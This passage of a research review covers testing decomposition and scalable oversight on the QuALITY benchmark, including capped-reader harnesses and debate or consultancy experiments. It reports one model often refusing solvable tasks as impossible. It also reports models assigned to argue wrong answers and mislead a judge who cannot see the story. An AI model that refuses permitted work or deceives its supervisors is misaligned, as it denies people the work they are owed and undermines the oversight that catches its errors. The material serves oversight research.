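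They measure this with an index that compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, for an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the top five scores spanned 11.4 points and the index was 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation. Their 60 benchmarks include QuALITY, and 29 of the 60 reached that level.

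How saturated a benchmark appears depends a good deal on how they calculate the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. QuALITY's test set of 2,128 questions then counts as about 46. If the top scores were around 90%, QuALITY would be rated highly saturated whenever the best and fifth-best models were within 3.7 points of each other. With all 2,128 questions counted, they would have to be within about half a point. Counting every question makes little difference to the order of the benchmarks, but it moves more than 80% of them into a different category.

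The formula also leaves out the second condition. It uses the best score so far in place of the highest possible score, so a benchmark gets a high index when all the leading models are stuck at the same mediocre level. LiveBench's top models had clustered around 79%, and its index was 0.99, which Akhtar and colleagues themselves interpret as stagnation.

GPT-5-mini's 80.6% is the score of one small model, so it can't show whether QuALITY meets either condition. That would require giving the same questions and the full texts to several of the strongest models, whose scores would probably cluster near the top. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the usual recipe for reasoning tests is obsolete. The recipe calls for text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do better than AI within a few hours. QuALITY fits this description closely,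 except that its human readers need only half an hour and no special expertise. Scores can rise quickly even on tests designed to strain a model's context window. Claude Mythos reached 80% on one such test, where earlier models had scored below 40%.

Pang and colleagues keep QuALITY's test answers private, but this may not have done much to prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only eight of the benchmarks they studied were private. The most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and a small number of questions, and QuALITY is about five years old.

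An experimenter testing decomposition needs to know how far the chosen reader is from the best achievable score. Other models' scores matter much less, so saturation isn't quite the right measure. If the five best models all scored 85%, QuALITY could no longer rank them, but a method that corrected the remaining mistakes could still gain up to 15 points. If they scored 90%, 92%, 94%, 96% and 98%, QuALITY could rank them well enough, but the best one would have almost nothing left to gain.

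### The room for each purpose

GPT-5-mini already leaves fairly little room for improvement for a capability test. Decomposing the hard questions could raise its score by at most 19 points, and a gain of about nine would match careful human readers. Some of the remaining points may be out of reach because the answer key is wrong. Stronger models presumably leave less room.

The questions are hard to divide too. When Pang and colleagues classified 500 of them, about a third asked for a description, such as how a character feels about the crew. Slightly fewer asked why something happened, and 28% required interpretation or an understanding of symbolism. (A question could belong to more than one group.) Only 3.8% asked which option was false or didn't happen, a kind of question that is easy to divide because separate workers can check one option each. GPT-5-mini also seems to be good at the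 work that division makes easier. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that it tended to beat the raters on details buried in long passages, such as exact durations, while the raters tended to do better on questions that need an intuitive reading. They base the second observation on very few questions, but it suggests that giving a worker fewer pages wouldn't fix many of GPT-5-mini's remaining mistakes.

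Decomposition might still have a small benefit, but detecting it would take far more than 16 questions. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) used all 2,086 questions in QuALITY's development set to compare two multi-stage methods that search a text for relevant material with simpler approaches, including giving the model the full document. With that many questions, the sampling error on a score near 80% is less than two percentage points.

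A supervision test leaves more room for decomposition. GPT-5-mini made 35 mistakes on the 180 test questions. Hurried raters answered 16 of those correctly, but no confidence rule used their answers to raise the score, so better methods could still improve it. But a model with 97% accuracy would make only five or six mistakes on the same questions, so the experimenter would need either thousands of questions or deliberately wrong answers.

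## Limits on how much a reader may take in

To get a leading model to divide up a QuALITY story, an experimenter has to stop it from reading the whole text. This is an imposed limit, a restriction on a reader who could do more without it. A good limit is hard to set. A loose one lets one worker read nearly everything, and an unfamiliar one can produce bad results just because the workers don't know how to handle it.

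### Four choices and a test

Every imposed limit involves four choices:

- What to cap. Experimenters have capped the characters a person may read, the minutes a person may spend and the tokens a model may handle in one call.
- Whom to cap. The limit may apply to every worker, or only to a judge whose helpers can still read everything.
- What workers may pass to each other. If a worker can copy out its whole page for the next one, the cap hardly matters.
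- How to enforce the cap. Software can cut a model off at an exact token. With people, the experimenter may have to trust participants to admit that they have already seen another part of the text.

Suppose that a story is 6,300 tokens long, a bit more than the QuALITY average, and that no worker may handle more than 1,000 tokens. Reading it takes seven workers. Another worker has to combine their reports under the same cap, and so can take only about 140 tokens, or 105 words, from each. Other caps on the same story work out like this:

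| Cap (tokens) | Workers needed to read the story | Room for each report (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 143 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 500 |
| 4,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 8,000 | 1 | – |

A text of L tokens with a cap of c needs roughly L/c workers, and each report can have roughly c²/L tokens. Halving the cap cuts the maximum length of each report to about a quarter. Reports must be even shorter in practice, because the question, the instructions and the worker's own reasoning also use tokens. If they use 200 of the 1,000, the story needs eight workers and each report can have only 100 tokens. Adding layers, so that nobody combines more than two or three reports, allows longer reports but creates more chances for a detail to get lost.

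If each worker may read up to 8,000 tokens, one worker can read the whole story, so the experiment doesn't test decomposition. A limit of 4,000 tokens barely tests it, because two workers can each read half the story and write roughly 1,500 words about it.

A cap binds if it stops a reader from doing something that would have helped. Arithmetic alone can't show this, because the answer to a question may be on a single page, as it is for the worker who gets the opening of *The Soul Eaters*. A better test is to have the same reader answer comparable questions unaided, with and without the cap. If the scores are about the same, the cap doesn't bind.

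### Ten minutes or 650 characters

Ought began with a cap on time. In the autumn of 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. They started 40 problems and solved four. In total they spent 48 hours, or 72 minutes per problem, which is within the 20 to 90 minutes that one player would have needed alone. (They spread the time unevenly, though, and only 25 of the problems got more than five players.)

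The notes had no length limit. One player recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document, and in a few cases needing the full ten minutes just to read what others had tried. On another problem, a chain of 41 players missed a one-line bug, probably because nobody had enough time to find it. Ought didn't run a careful comparison with people working alone, and the players were new to the format, so practice might have helped a lot.

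Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) limits reading instead. It describes judges who could read at most 650 characters, or about 120 words, while deciding a question such as what a critic thought of an album. Two experts had read the whole review. One answered honestly and the other tried to make a wrong answer sound plausible, but neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six further questions. Both experts answered each one, and a new judge with the same 650-character limit had to decide which answer to believe, perhaps after asking more questions. The process ended only when judges chose without asking anything.

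If every judge used all six questions, there would be 42 questions across two layers and 258 across three. In one extreme case, the first judge still had no answer after 22 people had worked on 195 assignments for 42 questions over more than two months. To keep the work manageable, Ought later had the two experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest.

Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. It had expected participants to find good ways of asking questions as they tried to win, but many of their strategies depended on the particular rules or on the texts being music reviews. Participants also misread questions and texts, so Ought started giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote.

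### Arguments checked one step at a time

In its 2020 study of film reviews, Ought set the structure of the argument in advance. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it whose truth or falsehood seemed at least 90% certain. The expert then built a short argument for the claim, whether or not it was true, from quotations and sometimes subclaims. A second expert picked quotations to rebut each step.

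Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely the claim in it was, given the evidence. Most steps had up to 200 characters of evidence and 200 of rebuttal, from a review that might run to 5,000. Ought accepted the overall claim only if the judges found every step likely, so a single weak step was enough to reject it. The main analysis covers 49 reviews and 2,722 judgments. The accuracy column below counts both true claims accepted and false claims rejected:

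| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Adding subclaims seems to have made little difference, since four points is far less than the sampling error. The 69% accuracy is probably too high, because Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the judgments. With other cut-offs, accuracy fell to 59% or 55%, and rejecting every claim would have scored about 51%. Few false claims passed, which is encouraging, but more than half of the true ones failed.

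Ought also reviewed the errors by hand, using one fixed set of cut-offs. Judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they missed that part of the claim had no support. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which could equally describe immature people in their twenties, as Ebert intended. Elsewhere the review mentioned that one of them had graduated from college. The evidence against the claim was scattered through the review, and the second expert could not easily fit it into 200 characters.

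Limiting rebuttals to quotations made this worse. A review doesn't list what it leaves out, so an expert who saw that a claim had no support had nothing to quote to show it. Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals in their own words and building deeper arguments. Evans (2020) announced the study online in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. A reader, Wei Dai, replied that the results didn't seem very conclusive and that there seemed to be no later update.

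### Five minutes and an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues set a five-minute limit for the human participants but not for the assistant. Reading an average QuALITY text in that time means reading nearly 800 words a minute, several times the usual rate. Participants scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the assistant, which had the whole story and scored between 59.2% and 66.9% by itself.

The time limit clearly constrained the four people in these results, who scored 45 points below untimed readers when they worked alone. It hardly constrained the speed-reader whom the team excluded. Excluding that person makes sense, because someone who can read the story in five minutes doesn't need a helper, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes it harder to see when help is useless. Limiting how many characters of text each person could read would have avoided the problem, because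 fast readers couldn't have read more than slow ones.

With the assistant, participants closed 63% of the gap between hurried and untimed readers. Many used it for searching, asking for a quotation that contained the answer and then looking for it in the story. If the assistant gave a paraphrase instead, that often still included an unusual word, such as the name of a weapon, that they could search for. They found the assistant less useful for questions of interpretation, where it tended to make things up.

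Combining the four participants' answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy with the assistant to 86%. Without the assistant, the combined answers were right 50% of the time, barely better than a single person's. Combining answers may have helped because each participant could question the assistant differently. But on 89 of the 100 questions, the combined answer had the highest possible confidence, so a supervisor would have no reason to recheck the roughly 11 of those answers that were wrong.

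The assistant had the whole story, so nobody in this experiment divided it. The results show how well a hurried person can use an imperfect assistant, but not whether several readers with a part each could have done the same.

### Models that split a document themselves

Limiting how much a model can take in requires a harness, a program that holds the text and controls what the model can see. Sandlund built a simple one with two tools. One reads a chosen range of tokens, and the other starts a fresh copy of the model on a subtask that the first copy writes. Each copy has 8,000 tokens for everything, including its instructions, the text it reads, its reasoning and any replies from copies it started. When a copy finishes, the parent copy that started it receives only the final answer, not the text behind it. If a copy exceeds its limit, the parent receives only an error message.

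Sandlund trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on worked examples of two main ways to divide a document. One of these, tree reduction, is for questions where order doesn't matter. A copy of the model splits its range of the document in half and gives each half to another copy, which does the same, until the pieces are small enough to read. The copies at the bottom each produce a result for their piece, and each parent merges two results into one.

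Merging is simple when the question asks for a total, but one training question asks in how many sections the sentences with a proper noun outnumber those without. Because a section can run across two pieces, a copy at the bottom has to report both counts for every section it sees and leave the comparison to the top copy. The top copy has to plan for this and word its instructions so that they stay clear when passed down through several layers.

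Sequential folding is for questions where order matters, such as how high a running total gets. The first copy of the model reads a slice, writes down the total and the peak so far, and passes both to a new copy along with the rest of the document. Each copy has to wait for the one before, whereas tree reduction allows many copies to work at the same time.

### How scores fall with length

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test on which Sandlund's main claim rests. Each document in OOLONG-synth is a long list of short texts with dates and user IDs. The model has to classify the texts before it can answer questions about totals, particular users or changes over time. A numerical answer loses a quarter of its remaining credit for each unit of error, so an answer off by three scores 0.42.

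The team tested models on 400 questions at each length, with the entire document in the context window. Scores are percentages:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | 77.7 | 64.6 | 50.1 | 40.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
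| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |

All of these models are older than the best ones of late 2026, but the decline is steep and consistent. Scores rose by only 1 to 11 points when the team wrote the correct label next to each text, so classifying the texts is not the main difficulty.

Some of the low scores have little to do with reading. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but did much worse, largely because it often called the task impossible and refused. With documents of 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned for so long at that length that it hit its output limit and gave no answer 64% of the time. A harness that splits the document could score higher than such models do alone just by giving them tasks small enough to attempt.

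OOLONG-synth is also unusually easy to divide. Bertsch and colleagues point out that a program could have a model label each text separately and then count the labels itself. Their other test, OOLONG-real, uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, in which players return to earlier events and sometimes revise them. An agent that used GPT-5 to search the transcripts for relevant lines scored 16 to 18 points lower than GPT-5 did when it read one or two whole episodes. This suggests that results on lists may not carry over to stories, although searching a text is different from dividing it among readers.

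### Did the small model catch up?

Sandlund reports that the trained model, with 8,000 tokens per copy, performs as well as GPT-5.4 with the whole document once documents exceed 40,000 tokens. These are the OOLONG-synth scores:

| Document length (tokens) | GPT-5.4, whole document | Small trained model, 8,000-token cap | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 71.8% | 60.6% | −11.2 |
| 20,000 | 66.6% | 54.0% | −12.6 |
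| 40,000 | 60.0% | 53.5% | −6.5 |
| 80,000 | 53.9% | 56.1% | +2.2 |
| 160,000 | 55.6% | 46.4% | −9.2 |
| 320,000 | 47.9% | 47.0% | −0.9 |

Above 40,000 tokens, the small model is slightly ahead at one length, clearly behind at the next and about level at the last. Each row is based on only 30 questions, so the margin of error on a single score could be up to 18 points either way. Chance is presumably also why GPT-5.4 scored higher at 160,000 tokens than at 80,000.

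Over the last three rows combined, GPT-5.4 averages 52.5% and the small model 49.8%. With 90 questions, there could be no real difference, or the small model could be ten points worse. So Sandlund's claim of parity may well be right, but the data don't establish it. It is still impressive that such a small model came this close when no copy could read more than a fortieth of the longest documents.

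RULER gives less favourable results. GPT-5.4 does about equally well on RULER documents of every length, scoring around 95% even at 320,000 tokens, so dividing them up could barely improve its score. The capped model matched it at 10,000 tokens but fell to 86% at 320,000. It did worst at finding the most common words in a long list, where its score fell from 100% to 18%. To save space, each copy reports only the words that look frequent in its own part. In a long enough document, the right words no longer stand out in any one part, so copies drop them before the totals can be added up. A minor detail that recurs throughout a story could be lost in much the same way.

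The comparison can't isolate the effect of splitting, because the two models differ in size and training as well as in how they read. Before training, the same small model scored 53.6% at 10,000 tokens and 38.8% at 40,000 when given the whole document. The trained and capped version scored 7 and 15 points higher at those lengths, but 2 points lower at 20,000 tokens. Some of the gains could come from the training alone. To separate the effects of training and splitting, Sandlund would have had to test the trained model on whole documents as well.

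### Removing the cap but keeping the harness

*PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) includes a control of this kind. A lead agent gets the question but never sees the document. It sends a query to a group of readers, each of which has one chunk of at most 4,096 tokens and returns either a short finding or nothing. The lead agent can then ask a follow-up question based on what it has learned, for up to 12 rounds. The researchers trained only the lead agent, rewarding it for correct answers.

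The questions require combining facts from different Wikipedia paragraphs, which the team buried among irrelevant ones. In the control, the trained lead agent worked with one reader that had the entire document. Every model in this comparison is Qwen3.5-4B, and each length has 128 questions:

| Arrangement | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 tokens | 896,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model reads everything | 75.8% | 68.0% | 34.4% |
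| Untrained lead agent, readers with chunks | 72.9% | 76.0% | 72.9% |
| Trained lead agent, one reader with everything | 83.9% | 74.5% | 53.1% |
| Trained lead agent, readers with chunks | 85.7% | 85.4% | 85.4% |

Splitting the document adds 32 points at 896,000 tokens. At 7,000 tokens, close to the length of the longest QuALITY texts, it adds less than two points, which is well within the sampling error. The total gain over a single untrained model at 7,000 tokens is ten points. Nearly all of that gain remains in the control, where one reader has the whole document, so it must come from the trained lead agent. Without the control, the gain could easily have been attributed to splitting.

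These settings wouldn't limit the lead agent much on a short story. An average QuALITY text would need two readers, and each can return up to 512 tokens per query. Over 12 rounds, the lead agent could receive 12,288 tokens, more than twice the length of the story. A cap on what workers pass to each other therefore has to cover the total as well as each message.

Asking several rounds of questions has an advantage over a sequential fold. Li and colleagues tested MemAgent, an earlier system that reads one chunk at a time and keeps rewriting a short memory. When they reversed the order of the facts, so that a clue came before the information that made it relevant, MemAgent's accuracy dropped sharply. It either left the clue out of its memory or dropped it before it became useful. PARSER's accuracy stayed about the same, because the lead agent can send every reader back to its chunk with a better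 question. Fiction writers often plant clues before their relevance is clear, so a fold may be a poor method for stories even when each step is easy.

### When workers don't know how to use the harness

Before training the small model, Sandlund tried the harness with models that had not been trained to use it, including some of the strongest available. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 delegated only occasionally. Sometimes they tried to read the entire document in one copy, although the instructions said it wouldn't fit, and sometimes they passed the original question to a helper word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 split the document by range to stay within the limit, but it created so many copies that a 100-question test cost more than $300, and it still overcounted.

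Sandlund compared the small model with GPT-5.4 reading the whole document. Putting GPT-5.4 under the same cap, without training it to divide tasks this way, would have been a poor test of decomposition. A low score could mean that the task doesn't divide well or that GPT-5.4 had never learned how to divide it. Training data contains plenty of continuous text but, at least until recently, few examples of models delegating parts of a document to copies of themselves.

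Li and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Averaged over all lengths, training raised MemAgent's accuracy on the questions in the table above from 45% to 79%, but PARSER's only from 74% to 85%. They think this is because PARSER's lead agent makes requests in a format that the underlying model already knows, while MemAgent requires the model to keep a kind of memory it has never seen. Someone who tested only the untrained MemAgent would have concluded that reading in chunks fails badly on long documents.

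Familiarity is probably not the whole explanation, though. On a second set of questions that neither system had trained on, training raised MemAgent's score by only six points, so much of its earlier gain may have come from learning what the first set was like.

A model can sometimes divide a problem well once it is told how. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on hard problems made of many connected parts. On the mathematics problems, it scored 26% by itself, 5.6% with their recursive harness, and 32% with the harness and a prompt that explained how to break the problems down. They also found that training a small model on 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks improved its use of the harness, with a median gain of 28% over four tests.

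Ought's experiments with people are open to the same doubt. The relay players had little practice, and the judges of music reviews had to invent their own strategies in occasional sessions. Ought concluded that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on the problem. So its results are weak evidence that people can't do this kind of work in small pieces, though they are better evidence that people don't learn to do it quickly.

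An experimenter can check for unfamiliarity by keeping the harness and raising the cap until one worker can read the whole text. If the score stays low, the cause is the harness or the workers' lack of practice, not the division of the text. Letting workers practise on other texts first would also help.

Training is another difficulty, because it can supply the decomposition that the experiment was supposed to test. Sandlund's examples showed the small model when to use a tree and when to use a fold, on tasks similar to those in the tests. The model still had to apply this to new questions and much longer documents, but its scores are better evidence that small workers can carry out a good plan than that they can devise one.

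## Hiding the story from the judge

An experimenter can hide the whole story from the judge instead of limiting how much each reader sees. Helpers read the story, argue about the answer and send quotations, and the judge sees only what they send.

This creates an information gap, where the helpers have seen something the judge hasn't. It differs from an ability gap, where both have seen the same material but the helpers understand it better. A longer context window doesn't close an information gap, since a judge with room for a million tokens still can't read a story it isn't given. This has made the design popular with debate researchers, and most of the encouraging results for debate on QuALITY come from it.

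### How a hidden-passage debate works

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, describe a version that later experiments have largely followed:

1. The experimenter takes a question from the hard subset and keeps two of its four options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.
2. Two copies of a model read the whole story. Each must defend one of the answers, whether or not it is true.
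3. Each copy writes an argument of up to 150 words and puts its quotations from the story in special tags. Both write at the same time, so neither can respond to the other until the next round.
4. A program searches the story for each quotation. It labels exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified, and the judge's instructions say to trust only verified quotations.
5. After three rounds, the judge reads the transcript, which has at most 900 words, and picks an answer.

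The program checks only that the quoted words appear in the story, not that they are relevant or fairly chosen. Suppose two debaters argue about what happened to Dennis Brooke as a result of his night in the Jovian Chamber. One wrongly claims that a Martian robbed him. That debater can quote the Martian's attack, and the program will verify the quote. The other debater can quote the passage in which the patrol grounds Dennis, and add that the attack comes later and that nobody takes his money.

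The judge cannot check that last point. But the first debater has read the whole story and wants to win, so it would presumably have quoted a robbery if there were one. When a debater claims that something never happens in the story, the opponent's failure to quote a counterexample is therefore some evidence for the claim.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, a method from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge questions a single consultant, who argues for the correct answer half the time and for the wrong one otherwise. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training a model on human ratings. The consultant may write as much as two debaters combined.

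### How much of the story gets through

The information gap depends on how much the helpers may quote. Michael and colleagues let each debater write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotations. Their stories averaged 27,700 characters, so two debaters could quote at most 1.8% of a story in each round. On average, human debaters quoted 362 of the 500 characters available per round and debates lasted 2.7 rounds, so the judge saw about 980 characters, or 3.5% of the story. Human consultants quoted more and their sessions lasted longer, so their judges saw 5.8%.

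With enough rounds, the debaters could reveal the entire story. To discourage this, the researchers charged judges for each extra round:

judge's score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge extends the session. A judge who is immediately certain and correct scores 0, and one who gives 50% at the start and stops scores −1.

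Khan and colleagues limited the length of the transcript instead. Their median story was about 7,000 tokens, or 5,250 words, so even a 900-word transcript made up entirely of quotations could contain only about 17% of it.

In experiments at Anthropic in 2023, debaters could quote as much as they liked. The researchers planned to add a penalty or a limit if the amount of quoted text rose sharply, but it stayed roughly constant, so they never needed one. Without a limit, though, the information gap depends on how much the debaters choose to quote, and a debater with the correct answer may have a good reason to quote the whole story.

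### Null results, then a gain with skilled debaters

The first attempts to use debate to help people answer QuALITY questions failed. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds with the story and one written argument for each of two answers. The arguments did not improve accuracy, although extracts that people had selected from the story did. A second experiment that year added a round of counter-arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) write in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that neither experiment significantly improved judges' accuracy.

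Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. They hid the story, let judges ask questions and decide when to stop, and recruited people who were good at arguing. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team, and all of them took turns as debaters and judges. In some sessions, GPT-4 took the helpers' place, but the judge was always a person. The judges' accuracy was as follows:

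| Helpers | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

With human helpers, debate did ten points better than consultancy, a difference that is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 there was no detectable difference, probably because it was bad at defending wrong answers. Human consultants with the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time, compared with only 13% for GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 had the wrong answer (87%) than when it had the right one (74%). GPT-4 also wasted much of its quotation allowance, since 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

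The researchers didn't directly measure the judges' accuracy with no text or with the whole text. Chance is a reasonable figure for no-text accuracy, because judges began 91% of sessions within five points of 50%. The researchers estimated whole-text accuracy at 92.5% from the debaters' opinions of whether the official answers were right. On those figures, debate between people recovered 80% of the gap between no-text and whole-text accuracy, and human consultancy recovered 56%.

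The researchers also read the sessions that judges got wrong. In 46% of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer had missed important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could reply. Both problems seem fixable. The most common problem in consultancy, present in 52% of the failures, was that the judge never got the key evidence from a consultant who had an incentive to hide it. More skilled consultants would presumably make this worse.

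Judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. Consultancies and GPT-4 debates gave judges so little information per round that, with the penalty for extra rounds, the average judge would have scored better by answering 50% at the start. Only human debates beat that baseline, with an average score of −0.89. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael stresses that these results come from a single domain.

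### Training the debater and the judge

The Anthropic experiments replaced the people with versions of Claude 2. Each debater wrote a single opening statement without seeing its opponent's. The researchers trained the debater to win the judge's vote and the judge to predict the correct answer from the two statements.

After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% on 500 questions that neither model had trained on. A second judge, which trained on the same questions but never saw the arguments, stayed at about 67%. The advantage of seeing the arguments therefore grew from six points to nearly eleven. The second judge still scored well above chance, perhaps because the questions came from the whole dataset and not just the hard subset.

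The researchers didn't report how well the judge would do with the story, so the share of the gap that the trained judge recovered is unknown. It would be 47% if the judge scored 90% with the story, and 38% if it scored 95%. Training made the debaters more persuasive, but judges weren't clearly more accurate when both debaters were stronger.

### Both baselines

Khan and colleagues did find that better debaters helped. Their strongest debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that wrote 16 drafts of each argument. Another copy, which hadn't read the story, chose the most persuasive draft. The judges were either models or people. The researchers selected 21 people from 30 candidates based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions, to avoid using the correct answers to choose them.

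The main comparison used 47 questions. The table puts its results next to those of the earlier experiments, with the gap recovered wherever there are figures to calculate it from:

| Judge and debaters | No text | Consultancy | Debate | Whole text | Gap recovered by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | 50% (chance) | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) | 80% |
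| Claude 2 judging Claude 2, after training (Anthropic) | 67.0% | – | 77.7% | – | – |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (borrowed) | 97% |
| GPT-4-Turbo judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 62% |

The 97% for human judges is probably too high. Khan and colleagues didn't test people who had the stories, so they used the 89% accuracy that Pang and colleagues reported for careful readers on the entire hard subset. But Khan's team used only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, and they say 89% is probably too low for these. Debate recovered 80% of the gap if people with the story would score 95% on these questions, and 70% if they would score 100%.

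The last row is more trustworthy in one respect, because the same model took all the tests. But a score near 76% on only 47 questions has a sampling error of about 12 points. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate again recovered about 60% of the gap. Consultancy recovered only 13% in the smaller comparison, so nearly all the benefit for the model judge came from having two opposed helpers. Consultancy helped the people much more, recovering 62% of their gap even with the low ceiling of 89%.

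Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four models with various amounts of drafting and revision. When a debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate if that debater had a higher tournament rating. More persuasive debaters were better at defending either answer, but they improved more at defending the correct one. As consultants became more persuasive, however, they improved most at defending wrong answers, and the judge's accuracy fell.

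Letting the judge question the debaters made no difference to human judges' accuracy, which surprised the researchers, since a judge should know best what is still unclear. Filtering by the judges' confidence was more useful. Discarding judgments below 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions, and the remaining judgments were 94% accurate. Model judges' confidence was less reliable, as they tended to be overconfident and sometimes believed quotations that the program had marked as unverified.

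### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues then tested which parts of the transcript helped the model judge by having the debaters send only arguments, only quotations, or both. Arguments alone gave the worst results, because a debater with the wrong answer could make things up more easily. Quotations alone gave clearly better results than quotations with arguments. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find transcripts that include them more natural to read.

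This suggests that the judge benefited mainly from reading the right parts of the story, while the debaters' commentary did some harm. Kenton and colleagues interpret it in much the same way. They also point out that, in the same experiments, additional rounds of debate didn't make model judges more accurate, and the best scores came after one or two rounds. On QuALITY, an opening statement with good quotations seems to be about enough, even though debate is supposed to help by letting each side expose the flaws in the other's case.

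The result also fits the earliest experiment, in which extracts helped people but arguments didn't. The opponent may still be useful, because two debaters with opposite goals will probably choose a more balanced set of quotations than one consultant would, even if neither comments on the other's choices.

An experimenter could measure how much the opposition adds by having a neutral helper pick the same number of words from the story. If the judge did just as well with those, the benefit would come from the extracts alone. But the helper would have to be honest, and debate is meant for cases where the judge can't assume that.

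### Nine tasks, most with nothing to hide

Kenton and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with nine tasks, 128 questions per task and about five million model calls. In the main experiments, the helpers were always copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

Three of the tasks hid a text from the judge. One was QuALITY, another used short encyclopedia articles, and the third used experts' explanations of the answers to difficult science questions. Across these three tasks combined, debate did better than consultancy and better than no help, except when the judge was Gemma 7B, which did no better with a debate than without one. Every judge did best when it was given the text. Kenton and colleagues show the separate QuALITY scores in a chart without giving the numbers, so the exact gap can't be compared with Khan's.

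The other six tasks hid nothing. Five of them covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, and the sixth involved images. Any advantage that the helpers had on these came from being better at the task. On the five text tasks together, debate compared with the judge answering alone as follows:

| Judge | Effect of debate |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
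| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, the two judges in the middle, are the most informative, and for them the benefit was small or absent. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as its helpers, so neither represents a competent supervisor of a stronger model. On the image task, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could act as judge, debate made no significant difference.

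Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic-puzzle debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a mistake in its own reasoning, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument. A judge seldom has this kind of trouble using a short quotation from a story.

They suggest one reason for optimism is that developers train models to answer questions directly and rarely to judge debates. Training the judges might therefore help, as it did at Anthropic. The experiments also used debaters that hadn't trained against a judge, whereas most of the theoretical case for debate concerns debaters that have.

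In another part of the analysis, the consultant chose which answer to defend instead of being assigned one. On the tasks with a hidden text, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly 88% of the time. The judges usually agreed with it, including when it was wrong. When one of two debaters chose its answer and the other had to oppose it, the judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Because wrong choices were rare, judges were still more accurate overall with the consultant, so comparing the two methods by accuracy alone would hide the fact that judges caught more mistakes with debate.

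### QuALITY debates since 2024

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, so their scores show how much debate helped judges in 2023 and 2024, not how much it would help a current judge. Researchers have kept using the setup, though more to study how to train debaters than to measure the gap again. Arnesen, Rein and Michael found in 2024 that training models to win debates against copies of themselves made judges more accurate. *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a small course project by Fleming, also reports a benefit from debate, using models that were not optimised for persuasiveness.

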